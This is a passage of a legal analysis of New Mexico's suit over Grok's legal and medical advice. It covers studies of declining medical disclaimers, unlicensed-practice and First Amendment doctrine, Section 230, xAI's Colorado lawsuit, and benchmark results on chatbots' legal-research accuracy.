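The best evidence for the allegation that Grok has largely stopped giving disclaimers comes from medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 by OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 500 medical questions based on what people search for online, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

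Between February and April 2025, the researchers submitted each question three times to every language model they tested, for a total of 1,500 answers per model. They did the same with the images for models that could interpret them. They then looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

| Release year | Text answers with a disclaimer, average across models | Grok's text answers with a disclaimer |
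|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | No model tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 6% (Grok Beta) |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Not reported separately (Grok 2) |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 0% (Grok 3) |

Grok 3 gave no disclaimer with any of the images either. Grok Beta had given one for 22.2 percent of mammograms and chest X-rays and 3.3 percent of skin photographs.

These numbers support New Mexico, but "stopped" isn't very accurate for written questions, because Grok Beta had already left out the disclaimer 94 percent of the time. The change is much clearer for mammograms and chest X-rays. It also wasn't unique to xAI, since OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave no disclaimers on the text questions or the images. That doesn't excuse xAI, but it makes it harder to explain why New Mexico should single out Grok.

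The overall decline is also less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changed from year to year. The evidence that disclaimers declined is still fairly convincing, because the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave them for mammograms 11.7 percent of the time, the August version 1.7 percent of the time and the November version never.

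The study's definition of a disclaimer matters even more for the lawsuit. Advice to consult a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, because it does not state the model's own limitations. Grok 3 could therefore have told every user with chest pain to go to a hospital and still scored zero. For someone deciding what to do, that advice may be more useful than a reminder that Grok is not a physician. If New Mexico's complaint uses the same narrow definition, the companies could respond with examples of Grok telling people to see a lawyer.

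Sharma and colleagues asked no legal questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about the tenant. Even within medicine, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a warning in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about medication safety. How often a model gives warnings on medical questions may therefore be a poor guide to how often it does so on questions about leases. The researchers also reached the models through a programming interface, so they would have missed any standing notice a company displays in its app. Grok 3 dates from early 2025, and xAI has since released newer models.

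The study also doesn't show why the disclaimers disappeared. The researchers noted that the companies do not publish how these safeguards work. Training a model to give direct answers might remove disclaimers without anyone intending it. New Mexico would need internal messages or testimony to show that xAI or Musk chose to remove them.

The image models with more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to trust an accurate model too much, whereas a company could argue that better models need fewer warnings. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adjusted to how serious the case is. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, also from 2025, gave disclaimers for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays, which suggests that including one in every answer is at least possible.

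### The medical half of New Mexico's claim

New Mexico's statute on practicing medicine is easier to apply to a chatbot than its statute on practicing law. The Medical Practice Act defines practicing medicine to include offering or undertaking to diagnose or treat any disease by any means, and it has no equivalent of the words "in a court" in section 36-2-27, the law-practice statute. The definition also includes holding oneself out as authorized to practice, so a chatbot that did this, as Emilie did, would fit it whether or not it offered a diagnosis.

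Uploading one's own mammogram and asking what it means is close to asking for a diagnosis, while asking how doctors detect breast cancer is not. The state could also cite an October 2024 post in which Musk invited X users to submit X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to Grok and said Grok was already quite accurate. The post looks like an offer to interpret the images, and it would connect Musk personally with the medical answers.

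Frieth's worry about criminal punishment is also more realistic for medicine than for law. Practicing medicine without a license is a fourth-degree felony in New Mexico, while the state has had no general crime of practicing law without a license since 2011. The medical act exempts unpaid help in emergencies and home remedies within a family, but neither exemption seems to cover a company's chatbot. A civil ruling that Grok diagnoses its users could interest a prosecutor.

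### Whether a disclaimer can make advice lawful

A disclaimer works best against a charge of holding out, which means claiming to be a lawyer. The state can hardly make that charge if Grok's answer to the tenant includes a statement that Grok is not a lawyer. A disclaimer can also prevent deception if people notice it and the rest of the message doesn't contradict it. The FTC has long held that an advertisement whose main claim is false is deceptive even if the small print corrects it.

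A disclaimer's effect on unlicensed practice is less certain. New Mexico's cases suggest that unlicensed practice depends on the work done. In *Guardian Abstract* and *Salas*, the supreme court did not ask whether anyone had mistaken the title companies' or the credit union's employees for lawyers. Licensing laws often protect even people who know about a risk and would accept it. For example, a disbarred lawyer cannot practice even if he tells each client that he has been disbarred, and unlicensed surgery is illegal even if the patient signs a consent form.

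However, legal advice depends on trust more than surgery does. Stevens, dissenting in *Dacey*, treated a relationship of confidence as part of what made advice the practice of law, and a clear warning might prevent that relationship from forming. And if the law lets the tenant rely on her own judgment about the eviction, it seems odd to forbid her to use a program after a plain warning that it may be wrong.

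Both sides can cite the history of Quicken Family Lawyer. Judge Sanders banned the program despite its disclaimer, which suggests that a warning did not make it lawful under the old Texas statute. Legislators later exempted products with a clear warning, which supports giving weight to disclaimers, but they had to change the law to do so.

Some New York lawmakers want the opposite rule. Under the amended version of Gonzalez's bill, a chatbot's operator could not escape liability by telling users that they were dealing with a non-human system. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, but users could no longer sue under the bill. Dechert reported that the state senate passed the bill on May 26, but the official history in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows only an amendment that day and a referral to the rules committee on June 5. As quoted, the clause mentions only notices that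 the user is dealing with a machine, not warnings that the chatbot is no substitute for a lawyer.

Lawyers who advise technology companies have drawn strong conclusions about disclaimers from the Pennsylvania suit. McDermott tells clients that disclaimers are "not a safe harbor," and Troutman Pepper Locke warns that they may not protect a company. This is sensible advice for a business that wants to avoid being sued, but both firms rely mainly on Pennsylvania's decision to sue despite the disclaimers. That decision shows what the state believes, not how a court will rule. Cohen is more careful. He expects the disclaimers to play a role but leaves open whether they will be enough.

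A New Mexico judge would probably not let a warning excuse Grok for drafting the tenant's answer to the eviction suit, because choosing her defenses takes legal judgment. A warning might make a difference in a closer case, such as the late fee, particularly if Grok also changes what it tells her. Grok would still be telling her what to do if it told her not to pay the fee and added that this was not legal advice. It could instead explain the 5 percent cap, say that it has not seen her lease, and suggest that she call a legal aid office before Monday. That would leave the decision to her and to someone who can check the facts.

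The judge would also have to consider where the warning appears. Few people read terms of service, and the tenant may have accepted xAI's terms months before she got the notice. A warning there would be much less likely to stop her relying on a bad answer than one beside the advice.

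## Whether a state may forbid advice given in words

The placement of xAI's warning would not matter if New Mexico had no power to forbid the advice. The First Amendment prevents states from abridging the freedom of speech, and Grok's advice to the tenant about her eviction notice consists entirely of words. But most of what a lawyer sells also consists of words, and American courts were deciding who could practice in them well before the First Amendment existed.

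New Mexico can argue that its rule regulates conduct, because it reserves a kind of work for qualified people and words are just how the result reaches the client. Musk's companies can answer that the rule regulates speech, because nobody breaks it by thinking about the tenant's lease, only by telling her something. A judge who agrees with the companies on this point may still rule for the state, but will require a stronger justification for the rule.

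### What the state would have to show

Courts test such laws at three levels of strictness, which they call scrutiny.

| Level | When courts generally use it | What the law has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law regulates conduct and raises no real free-speech issue | It is rationally related to a legitimate interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law restricts speech regardless of its content, or burdens speech only while regulating conduct | It advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
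| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts speech because of its content | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

A ban on loudspeakers at night is content neutral because it applies whatever people say, while a ban on discussing evictions is content based because it applies only to that subject. A law that let people advise tenants to move out but not to fight the eviction would also discriminate by viewpoint, which courts almost never allow.

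States usually pass the rational-basis test and usually fail strict scrutiny. The outcome of intermediate scrutiny is harder to predict. It requires the state to show that the problem is real and that its rule directly addresses it, but the state does not have to choose the rule that restricts speech least.

### Justice White's test in *Lowe*

Justice Byron White tried to distinguish professional advice from publishing in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe was a registered investment adviser until the Securities and Exchange Commission revoked his registration because of criminal convictions. He kept selling investment newsletters, and the agency sued to stop him. The US Supreme Court ruled for Lowe without deciding the constitutional question, because it held that the statute exempted genuine publications that did not give personal advice.

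White, writing for three justices, would have relied on the First Amendment. In his view, a person practices a profession when he personally takes charge of a client's affairs and claims to exercise judgment for the client based on the client's circumstances. A state may require a license for this even if the work consists entirely of speech. Without that personal connection, a licensing rule restricts speech or publishing itself.

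White's test would protect Grok when it explains the three-day notice to anyone who asks. It is less clear whether the test would protect Grok's advice to fight the eviction. Lowe's subscribers all read the same newsletter, whereas Grok responds to the tenant's own notice, rent and dates. But nobody at xAI knows her circumstances, and the companies could say that Grok does not take charge of her affairs. Stevens's dissent in *Dacey* raises the same difficulty because it also depends on a personal relationship.

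### Pregnancy clinics in *NIFLA*

White's opinion never had a majority, but several appeals courts later treated what professionals tell their clients as a separate category of speech with weaker protection. The Supreme Court rejected that category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics for pregnant women to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion, and unlicensed clinics to disclose that they were unlicensed. Clinics that opposed abortion sued, and the Court held, five to four, that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

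Justice Clarence Thomas recognized two situations in which states have more freedom to regulate professionals' speech. They may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and they may regulate professional conduct even if doing so incidentally affects speech. He did not decide whether giving legal advice without a license counts as conduct.

To win, New Mexico therefore has to show that Grok's advice to the tenant is conduct, or else satisfy a stricter test. Calling the advice professional speech is not enough. *NIFLA* might help the state require a disclaimer, but only if the state can justify it well. In that case, the Court rejected the notice California required of unlicensed clinics because the state had shown only a hypothetical need for it and had made it too burdensome, requiring it in as many as 13 languages in some places.

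### A trade association in North Carolina

In *Capital Associated Industries v. Stein* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, applied *NIFLA* to legal practice. The case concerned an association of about 1,100 employers. Its members could call human resources experts for advice, but when a question became a legal one, the experts had to change the subject, end the conversation or refer the member to an outside lawyer. Even experts who were lawyers had to do this, because North Carolina has barred corporations from practicing law since 1931. The association wanted to answer legal questions and draft contracts and employee handbooks.

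The court upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that licensing rules determine who may act as a lawyer and affect speech only incidentally. It accepted the ban as a way to protect clients, whose interests might suffer if nonlawyer managers controlled the legal work.

This reasoning would let New Mexico forbid Grok to advise the tenant or write her answer. It also suggests that hiring lawyers to supervise Grok might not solve xAI's problem, at least in a state that bars corporations from practicing law. But the association's members were employers, and almost all of those who testified had already received advice from private lawyers, an alternative that a tenant behind on her rent probably doesn't have.

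### Volunteers who advise debtors

*Upsolve v. James* concerned people more like the tenant. Debt collection accounts for about a quarter of the suits in New York's state courts, and in 70 to 90 percent of those cases the person being sued never appears and loses by default. New York offers a one-page form with boxes for possible defenses, but some use terms few people know, such as "laches." Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to give free advice on whether to respond and how to fill in the form. One prospective volunteer was John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, and 114 people signed a petition saying they wanted free legal advice from him. Both sides agreed that the volunteers would break New York's rules on unauthorized practice.

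In 2022 Judge Paul Crotty temporarily barred New York from enforcing those rules against the program. He applied strict scrutiny because he considered the rules content based. He thought the state could protect debtors by requiring targeted training instead of a full law license.

In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit vacated his order. Judge Richard Sullivan agreed that the rules restricted speech. New York had argued that the rules covered the work of applying law to a client's facts, which comes before anyone speaks. Sullivan answered that the state would presumably not pursue a volunteer who worked out the advice and kept it to himself. But he considered the rules content neutral because they apply to anyone who advises a particular client, regardless of the client's side or the advice given, so only intermediate scrutiny applied.

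*Upsolve v. James*, a brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that this distinction makes no real difference. Under New York's rules, a volunteer may advise a debtor about money but not about the legal consequences of the debt, so the topic determines whether the advice is lawful. Similarly, a judge would have to read Grok's answer to the tenant to find out whether it concerned her legal rights or just her household budget. Sullivan responded that a rule can be content neutral even if applying it requires some examination of what a person said.

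On March 6, 2026, Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the case under the intermediate test. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he emphasized that Upsolve could publish its training guide, including its advice on when to raise each defense. The volunteers could not, however, advise a specific person about her own case. Kaplan considered it irrelevant whether their advice was reliable, because a state may make one rule for everyone who would give such advice. He also saw no need for evidence before ruling.

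Kaplan's opinion is probably New Mexico's best precedent on free speech. It would protect Grok's statement of the three-day rule but let the state forbid Grok to tell the tenant whether to fight. It is less clear how the opinion applies to her request for a written answer, because the Second Circuit left open whether drafting court papers is speech or conduct. If drafting is conduct, the state's position is even stronger.

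Part of the opinion's reasoning doesn't apply well to a chatbot, however. Kaplan described New York's rule as a restriction and not a prohibition, since anyone could give personal advice after getting a license. Upsolve's volunteers could also qualify for an exemption with two semesters of law school and supervision by an approved program. Grok can't attend law school, so unless New Mexico creates another way for software to qualify, a licensing rule prohibits its personal advice completely. The companies can argue that this burdens far more speech than New York's rule did.

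### Talk therapy in *Chiles*

Upsolve told the US Supreme Court about Kaplan's ruling in its *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (2026). The Court refused on March 30 to hear the case, Bloomberg Law reported in *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). The next day, the Court's decision in a case about counseling made the law on spoken advice less certain.

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, counseled clients only by talking with them. A state law forbade her to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but let her support a minor who was exploring an identity or undergoing gender transition. The lower courts treated the law as regulating professional conduct and refused to block it. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court sided with her 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by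 calling it treatment, and that Colorado was discriminating by viewpoint.

Gorsuch also wrote that a state may claim to restrict speech only incidentally in two situations. Either the speech is closely tied to conduct that is separately unlawful, or the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as a ban on outdoor fires does when it stops someone from burning a flag. It isn't enough that a law mostly regulates conduct. Neither situation covers Grok's advice that the tenant fight her eviction, because fighting an eviction is lawful and New Mexico's concern is that Grok may tell her something wrong.

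*Capital Associated Industries* is therefore weaker authority for a ban on advice than it was in 2019. The Second Circuit's decision in *Upsolve* is less vulnerable, because Sullivan had already accepted that advice is speech. The companies would have to attack his conclusion that the rule is content neutral, and *Chiles* helps them somewhat. There, Gorsuch relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a federal ban on assisting designated terrorist groups. The Court had treated that ban as content based when the government applied it to people who wanted to give expert advice, including advice on using international law to settle disputes. Advice on eviction law looks rather similar. The government still won in *Holder*, but it had a national security interest that New Mexico can't claim in the tenant's case.

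New Mexico's best answer is that its rule restricts people without a license, whether they would tell the tenant to pay, leave or fight. Colorado, by contrast, restricted a licensed counselor while conceding that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the same advice. Gorsuch observed that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, not dictated its members' opinions. This suggests that the Court did not intend to abolish licensing for work done in words, although Gorsuch did not say that every such rule is valid.

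He also required persuasive historical evidence before the Court would recognize a new exception, and pointed out that states apparently began licensing counselors only in 1976. Lawyer licensing is far older, but the early rules mainly covered court appearances, and bar associations campaigned against unlicensed advice elsewhere mostly in the first half of the 20th century. New Mexico's statute, from 1909, still refers to practice "in a court." The historical evidence therefore supports the state more strongly on the tenant's written answer than on a conversation about whether she should move out.

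Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question," at least in health care. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would not have applied heightened scrutiny even to Colorado's law. She quoted White's opinion in *Lowe* to argue that states keep their power over professions whose work involves speech. These three justices might accept a less demanding test for licensing rules, but they are not a majority.

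Commentators have drawn broader conclusions. *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, a Bloomberg Law opinion article, argues that the decision greatly reduces the power of governments and professions to limit what practitioners say. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that states can no longer defend a ban on certain AI recommendations as a rule about business conduct. NetChoice is right that calling a ban a conduct rule won't be enough, but a state that loses the argument about conduct can still defend a viewpoint-neutral rule under intermediate scrutiny, as New York did.

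The Court's refusal to hear *Upsolve* offers little guidance, because it is not a ruling on who was right. The justices could instead have sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Chiles*, as they often do with related cases. According to Suderman (2026), writing for the group that represented Ron Hines, in April they also left in place a Fifth Circuit decision in favor of Hines, a retired Texas veterinarian who e-mailed advice to animal lovers around the world. Texas had required him to examine an animal in person before giving advice about it. His case supports protection for personal advice given at a distance, but he was a trained veterinarian, so it does not establish that someone without qualifications may give such advice.

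If the judge in Santa Fe follows *Upsolve*, a rule against tailoring legal advice to the tenant's case will probably survive. But the judge isn't bound by that decision, and the outcome would be much less certain under strict scrutiny. A rule that stopped Grok from telling the tenant what notice the law requires would probably fail under either *Upsolve*'s test or strict scrutiny, because the state lets everyone else publish that information.

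### Whether a program's answers are speech

Upsolve's volunteers and Chiles were people who wanted to speak, but Grok has no First Amendment rights of its own. The companies therefore have to show that Grok's answers are the companies' own speech or that restricting those answers violates users' rights. If neither is true, New Mexico may need only a rational basis for its rule, which it surely has.

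The best-known ruling on this question is the May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway let most of them go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

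Conway's order was preliminary, and it left the company free to make the argument again with more evidence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the order. New Mexico can cite it to show that chatbot output isn't automatically protected, but not to show that such output is never speech.

xAI's argument for protection is that people at the company make expressive choices when they build a model. They select its training data, adjust its behavior and write its standing instructions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts under their own content rules. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, questioned whether this would hold if a company left such decisions to an AI system.

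The argument seems stronger for some of Grok's answers than for others. xAI may well have decided how Grok should discuss politics, but probably no one there had a view on late fees in Albuquerque. An answer about late fees could still be protected, since the Supreme Court has treated creating and distributing information as speech, and the publisher of an almanac has no opinion on most of its contents either. Unlike Grok's answer, however, the almanac was written or checked by people before it reached a reader.

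### The user's right to receive information

The companies may do better by relying on the tenant's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back certain foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients, so it did not matter whether a foreign government had a right to send the material. Likewise, the tenant might have a right to read what Grok writes even if neither Grok nor xAI has a right to say it.

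Conway accepted part of this reasoning in *Garcia*. She allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech, although she had not decided that the chatbot's output was speech.

Many people have a practical interest in that right. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers. If a court ruled against Grok alone, these people could still use other chatbots, but the same reasoning could apply to those too.

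The tenant's right could bring Grok's answers within the First Amendment, but a judge would still have to decide whether New Mexico had a good enough reason to restrict them by requiring a license. The people who signed Udo-Okon's petition wanted to hear his advice, and Upsolve still lost. Clients of an unlicensed adviser usually want the advice, so if their wishes were enough to defeat a licensing rule, no such rule for advice could survive.

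### xAI's suit over Colorado's AI law

xAI had already told a federal court that Grok's output is the company's speech. On April 9, 2026, it sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over a law that was due to take effect on June 30. The law required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unlawful differences in how AI systems treat them or affect them. It did not count efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

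xAI argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that this exception would force it to rebuild Grok around the state's opinions. The company also described developing a model as an expressive act, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that xAI also claimed the law was too vague, denied equal protection and regulated business outside Colorado.

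The US Justice Department intervened in the case on xAI's side on April 24, and three days later a magistrate judge approved an agreement to pause enforcement. The order gave xAI 28 days after any replacement law or final rules to ask for an injunction, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14, according to LawFuel, before the court had ruled on whether Grok's output is speech.

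Even a win for xAI in Colorado would have given it limited help in New Mexico, because it accused Colorado of imposing a viewpoint, and New Mexico's licensing rule does not favor any particular advice. The vagueness claim may be more useful, since New Mexico's courts have repeatedly declined to define legal practice. The Fourth Circuit rejected a vagueness claim in *Capital Associated Industries*, but that case concerned North Carolina, which defines legal practice by statute.

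The Colorado complaint could also hurt xAI. New Mexico has to show that a company, not just a program, is responsible for the advice the tenant received, and Torrez can quote xAI's statement that changing Grok's output would change xAI's own speech. In the same complaint, xAI undercuts the free-speech argument by explaining that language models learn "without being explicitly programmed with human-defined rules." A company may plead alternative defenses, but these would be uncomfortable to present together.

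xAI also acknowledged in the complaint that Grok was a "high-risk" system under Colorado's law because people rely on it in making important decisions. The law's list of such decisions included ones about legal services. This is not an admission that Grok practices law, since the category concerned who gets those services and on what terms, not the advice itself.

### Section 230, step by step

Section 230 could defeat the claim without any ruling on the First Amendment. Congress passed it in 1996 so that websites would not be liable for everything their users posted, and it overrides inconsistent state law. For its main protection to apply, a company has to satisfy three conditions:

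1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service," such as a website or app.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Someone else provided that information.

The companies can easily meet the first condition, since people reach Grok through a website, an app and X. Whether they meet the second is arguable. New Mexico will say it is suing over unlicensed work, not publication, but its claim depends on the words Grok produced.

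The third condition is the main obstacle. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so the same text can have more than one provider. If xAI helped create Grok's advice, xAI is a provider of that advice even though the tenant supplied the facts and the model learned from other people's writing.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Mexico, has distinguished between displaying content supplied by others and being responsible for developing it. In *Ben Ezra, Weinstein & Co. v. America Online* (2000), the court protected AOL when it displayed inaccurate stock information from outside companies. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), it denied protection to a website that sold confidential telephone records, because the website had paid outside researchers to obtain them and so was responsible for developing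 the unlawful content.

No outsider wrote Grok's advice to the tenant, so it is less like AOL's stock quotes than the telephone records were. The companies could argue that Grok is a neutral tool that rearranges existing material at a user's request. That argument would be plausible if Grok only displayed another person's X post about eviction, but it is much less plausible when Grok reads the tenant's notice, calculates what she owes and tells her to fight.

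Gorsuch suggested the same limit at the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about video recommendations. He said AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond selecting or arranging content, and assumed that such material would not be protected. Section 230's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it was not meant to cover what generative AI produces. Neither a remark at a hearing nor a sponsor's later opinion is binding, but both are consistent with the text. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

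xAI's free-speech argument makes this defense harder. If Grok's answers are xAI's own speech, as the company argued in Colorado, someone else did not provide them.

### Whether another federal measure overrides the suit

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The department first used the order to try to invalidate a state AI law when it intervened in Colorado.

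The order does not override New Mexico's suit, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. In Colorado, it focused on equal protection, according to LawFuel, although Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes it as also joining xAI's First Amendment argument. New Mexico's licensing rules contain nothing like Colorado's diversity exception. They also long predate chatbots and apply to everyone, so they are an odd target for an order about AI regulation.

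Congress could pass a statute that overrides state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Even the House's version of that moratorium allowed generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology. A future statute might be broader, but it would stop this claim only if it covered old professional licensing rules as well as new AI laws.

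### The best argument for each side

New Mexico's best argument is that it wants to regulate a service and would leave people free to discuss the law. Anyone may publish the eviction rules, criticize them or tell tenants in general when to fight an eviction. The state requires a license only when someone applies the law to one person's case, where that person is most likely to rely on a mistake. The requirement does not favor landlords or tenants. If the First Amendment protected Grok's personal advice, it would be hard to explain why a company could not hire untrained people to send the same advice by e-mail. The licensing of legal advisers would then apply to little besides court appearances and perhaps the drafting of documents.

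This is a good defense of the narrow reading of the state's theory, but not of the broad one that Frieth fears. If the state claimed that any answer about a person's rights was legal practice, it would give up the distinction Kaplan relied on, and the companies would have a much better chance of winning.

The companies' best argument is that New Mexico would punish useful, truthful advice along with bad advice, and leave the adviser no way to qualify. Gorsuch distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice suits partly because a malpractice plaintiff has to prove that bad care injured her, which leaves room for protected speech. The attorney general does not have to prove injury under New Mexico's 2011 act. The state could instead punish false claims about Grok's abilities, require a clear warning or make xAI pay for losses that its mistakes cause. Those alternatives might defeat the rule under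 strict scrutiny but probably not under intermediate scrutiny, where they would carry more weight if the state had no evidence that Grok's legal answers harm users.

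## How reliable chatbots' legal answers are

New Mexico alleges that Grok lacks the competence and reliability legal work requires. The state can win its unlicensed-practice claim without proving this, but evidence of bad answers would help it defend the restriction under the First Amendment and persuade a judge to grant an injunction. Ideally, the state would collect a large sample of questions New Mexicans asked Grok, have lawyers who know the state's law grade the answers, and compare them with the help those people could otherwise have found. The main published studies cover only parts of this. The best test of a recent Grok model used questions written by lawyers, and the studies of ordinary people with legal problems did not test Grok.

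### Tests that included Grok

The most useful numbers on Grok come from Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI models. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions about US law. Practicing attorneys based the questions on new situations so that the models could not simply repeat answers from their training data. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions, and had up to three hours per question.

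For each question, the attorneys listed the points a correct answer had to include, about nine on average. An answer counted as fully correct only if it included every point and its citations were sound. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. In a trial on 341 of these points, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87 percent of the time, slightly more often than the attorneys agreed among themselves.

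| Model | Fully correct with search | Partial credit with search | Fully correct without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 80.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.3% | 68.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

With search, Grok 4.3 came twelfth out of 13 models. It was the cheapest to run, at 24 cents per question, but MiniMax-M3 got almost twice as many questions fully right at only 36 cents. Without search, Grok tied for sixth place, so its main weakness seems to be finding and reading the law rather than remembering it. With search, it cited an average of four authorities per answer, less than half as many as Claude Opus 4.8.

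Grok got more than five out of six legal questions wrong under the test's rules, which count an answer as wrong if it misses a single point. The figure would be rather misleading if the state cited it to a judge without explaining that rule. A model that got each of nine points right 90 percent of the time would get all nine right on only about 39 percent of questions, if its mistakes were independent. But many of the missing points were important. Across all 13 models, about two-fifths of the failures involved a point that the attorneys had given the highest weight.

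The score also gives harmless and disastrous mistakes the same weight. If Grok failed to move the tenant's deadline from Saturday to Monday, she would hurry to pay and lose nothing, but if it gave her an extra week, she could lose her home. The test does not measure how often Grok makes disastrous mistakes, which a court would want to know when deciding whether the public needs protection.

The test also has no category for disputes between landlords and tenants. On average, the models got 44.2 percent of questions fully right in health law, their best area, and 14.9 percent in family law, their worst. The family law score is worrying because people often have no lawyer in that area, but it is an average for all the models. Vals also supplied its own search tools, and Grok may do better or worse with the ones xAI provides in its app and on X.

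Results like these go out of date quickly. In August, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, led the test's public leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, with 55.29 percent of its answers fully correct. That percentage is consistent with a set of 208 questions, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier scores. If xAI improves Grok before trial, the older results will still be relevant to penalties for past answers, but they will be weaker support for an injunction, which concerns Grok's future behavior.

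*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026) reports that Grok-1, a much older model than today's Grok, ranked first of four models on readability and consistency but third on accuracy in a test on Vietnamese legal texts. This is limited evidence about today's Grok or about New Mexico law, but it illustrates a problem for people without legal training, who can tell whether an answer is clear much more easily than whether it is right.

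### Earlier tests and comparisons with lawyers

Lawyers distrust chatbots in large part because language models hallucinate, meaning they tend to present false statements as fact. *Judge AI* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues at Stanford that found language models hallucinated between 58 and 88 percent of the time when asked legal questions. In 2025, Varun Magesh, Dahl and other colleagues published a test of AI research tools sold to lawyers. Drozdov and colleagues note that even those tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries.

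Those figures describe models that are now several generations old, and New Mexico would be wrong to present them as Grok's current error rate. The Vals test does not give a comparable rate for 2026, but 4.3 percent of the answers in it contained every required point and failed only because a link was invalid or did not lead to the cited authority. That is the minimum share with bad citations, since answers that failed for other reasons could have had them too. But most of the failures that Drozdov and colleagues describe are omissions, such as a missing statute or a missing controlling case. An omission may be harder for the tenant to discover than an invented case, because it gives her no citation to look up.

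The companies' best evidence is a study that Vals published in October 2025. Vals put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three AI products made for legal work, and compared their answers with those of lawyers who did their research the traditional way. All four products scored within four points of one another, and Legal Tech Monitor (2025) reported that they were more accurate than the lawyers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the leading sellers of legal research tools did not take part. Their absence matters little to this lawsuit, since ChatGPT is the product most like Grok.

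A state would struggle to argue that unlicensed programs are incompetent by nature if one of them researches the law more accurately than licensed lawyers. New Mexico could fairly answer that Grok was not in that comparison and did much worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the 2026 test. Grok 4.3 was behind most of its competitors in the 2026 test, but no lawyers took it, so the results don't show whether a typical lawyer would have scored more than 15.3 percent under the same rules.

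Scores on licensing exams are even less informative. Researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, but others have since disputed their methods and conclusions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests why exam scores can overstate a model's ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5 percent of the paper's multiple-choice questions correctly, but its written answers to other questions scored only 0.447 on an automated measure of correctness that runs from 0 to 1. The two scores can't be compared directly, but a model that can pick the right answer from a list will not necessarily write a good one when a tenant asks it a question.

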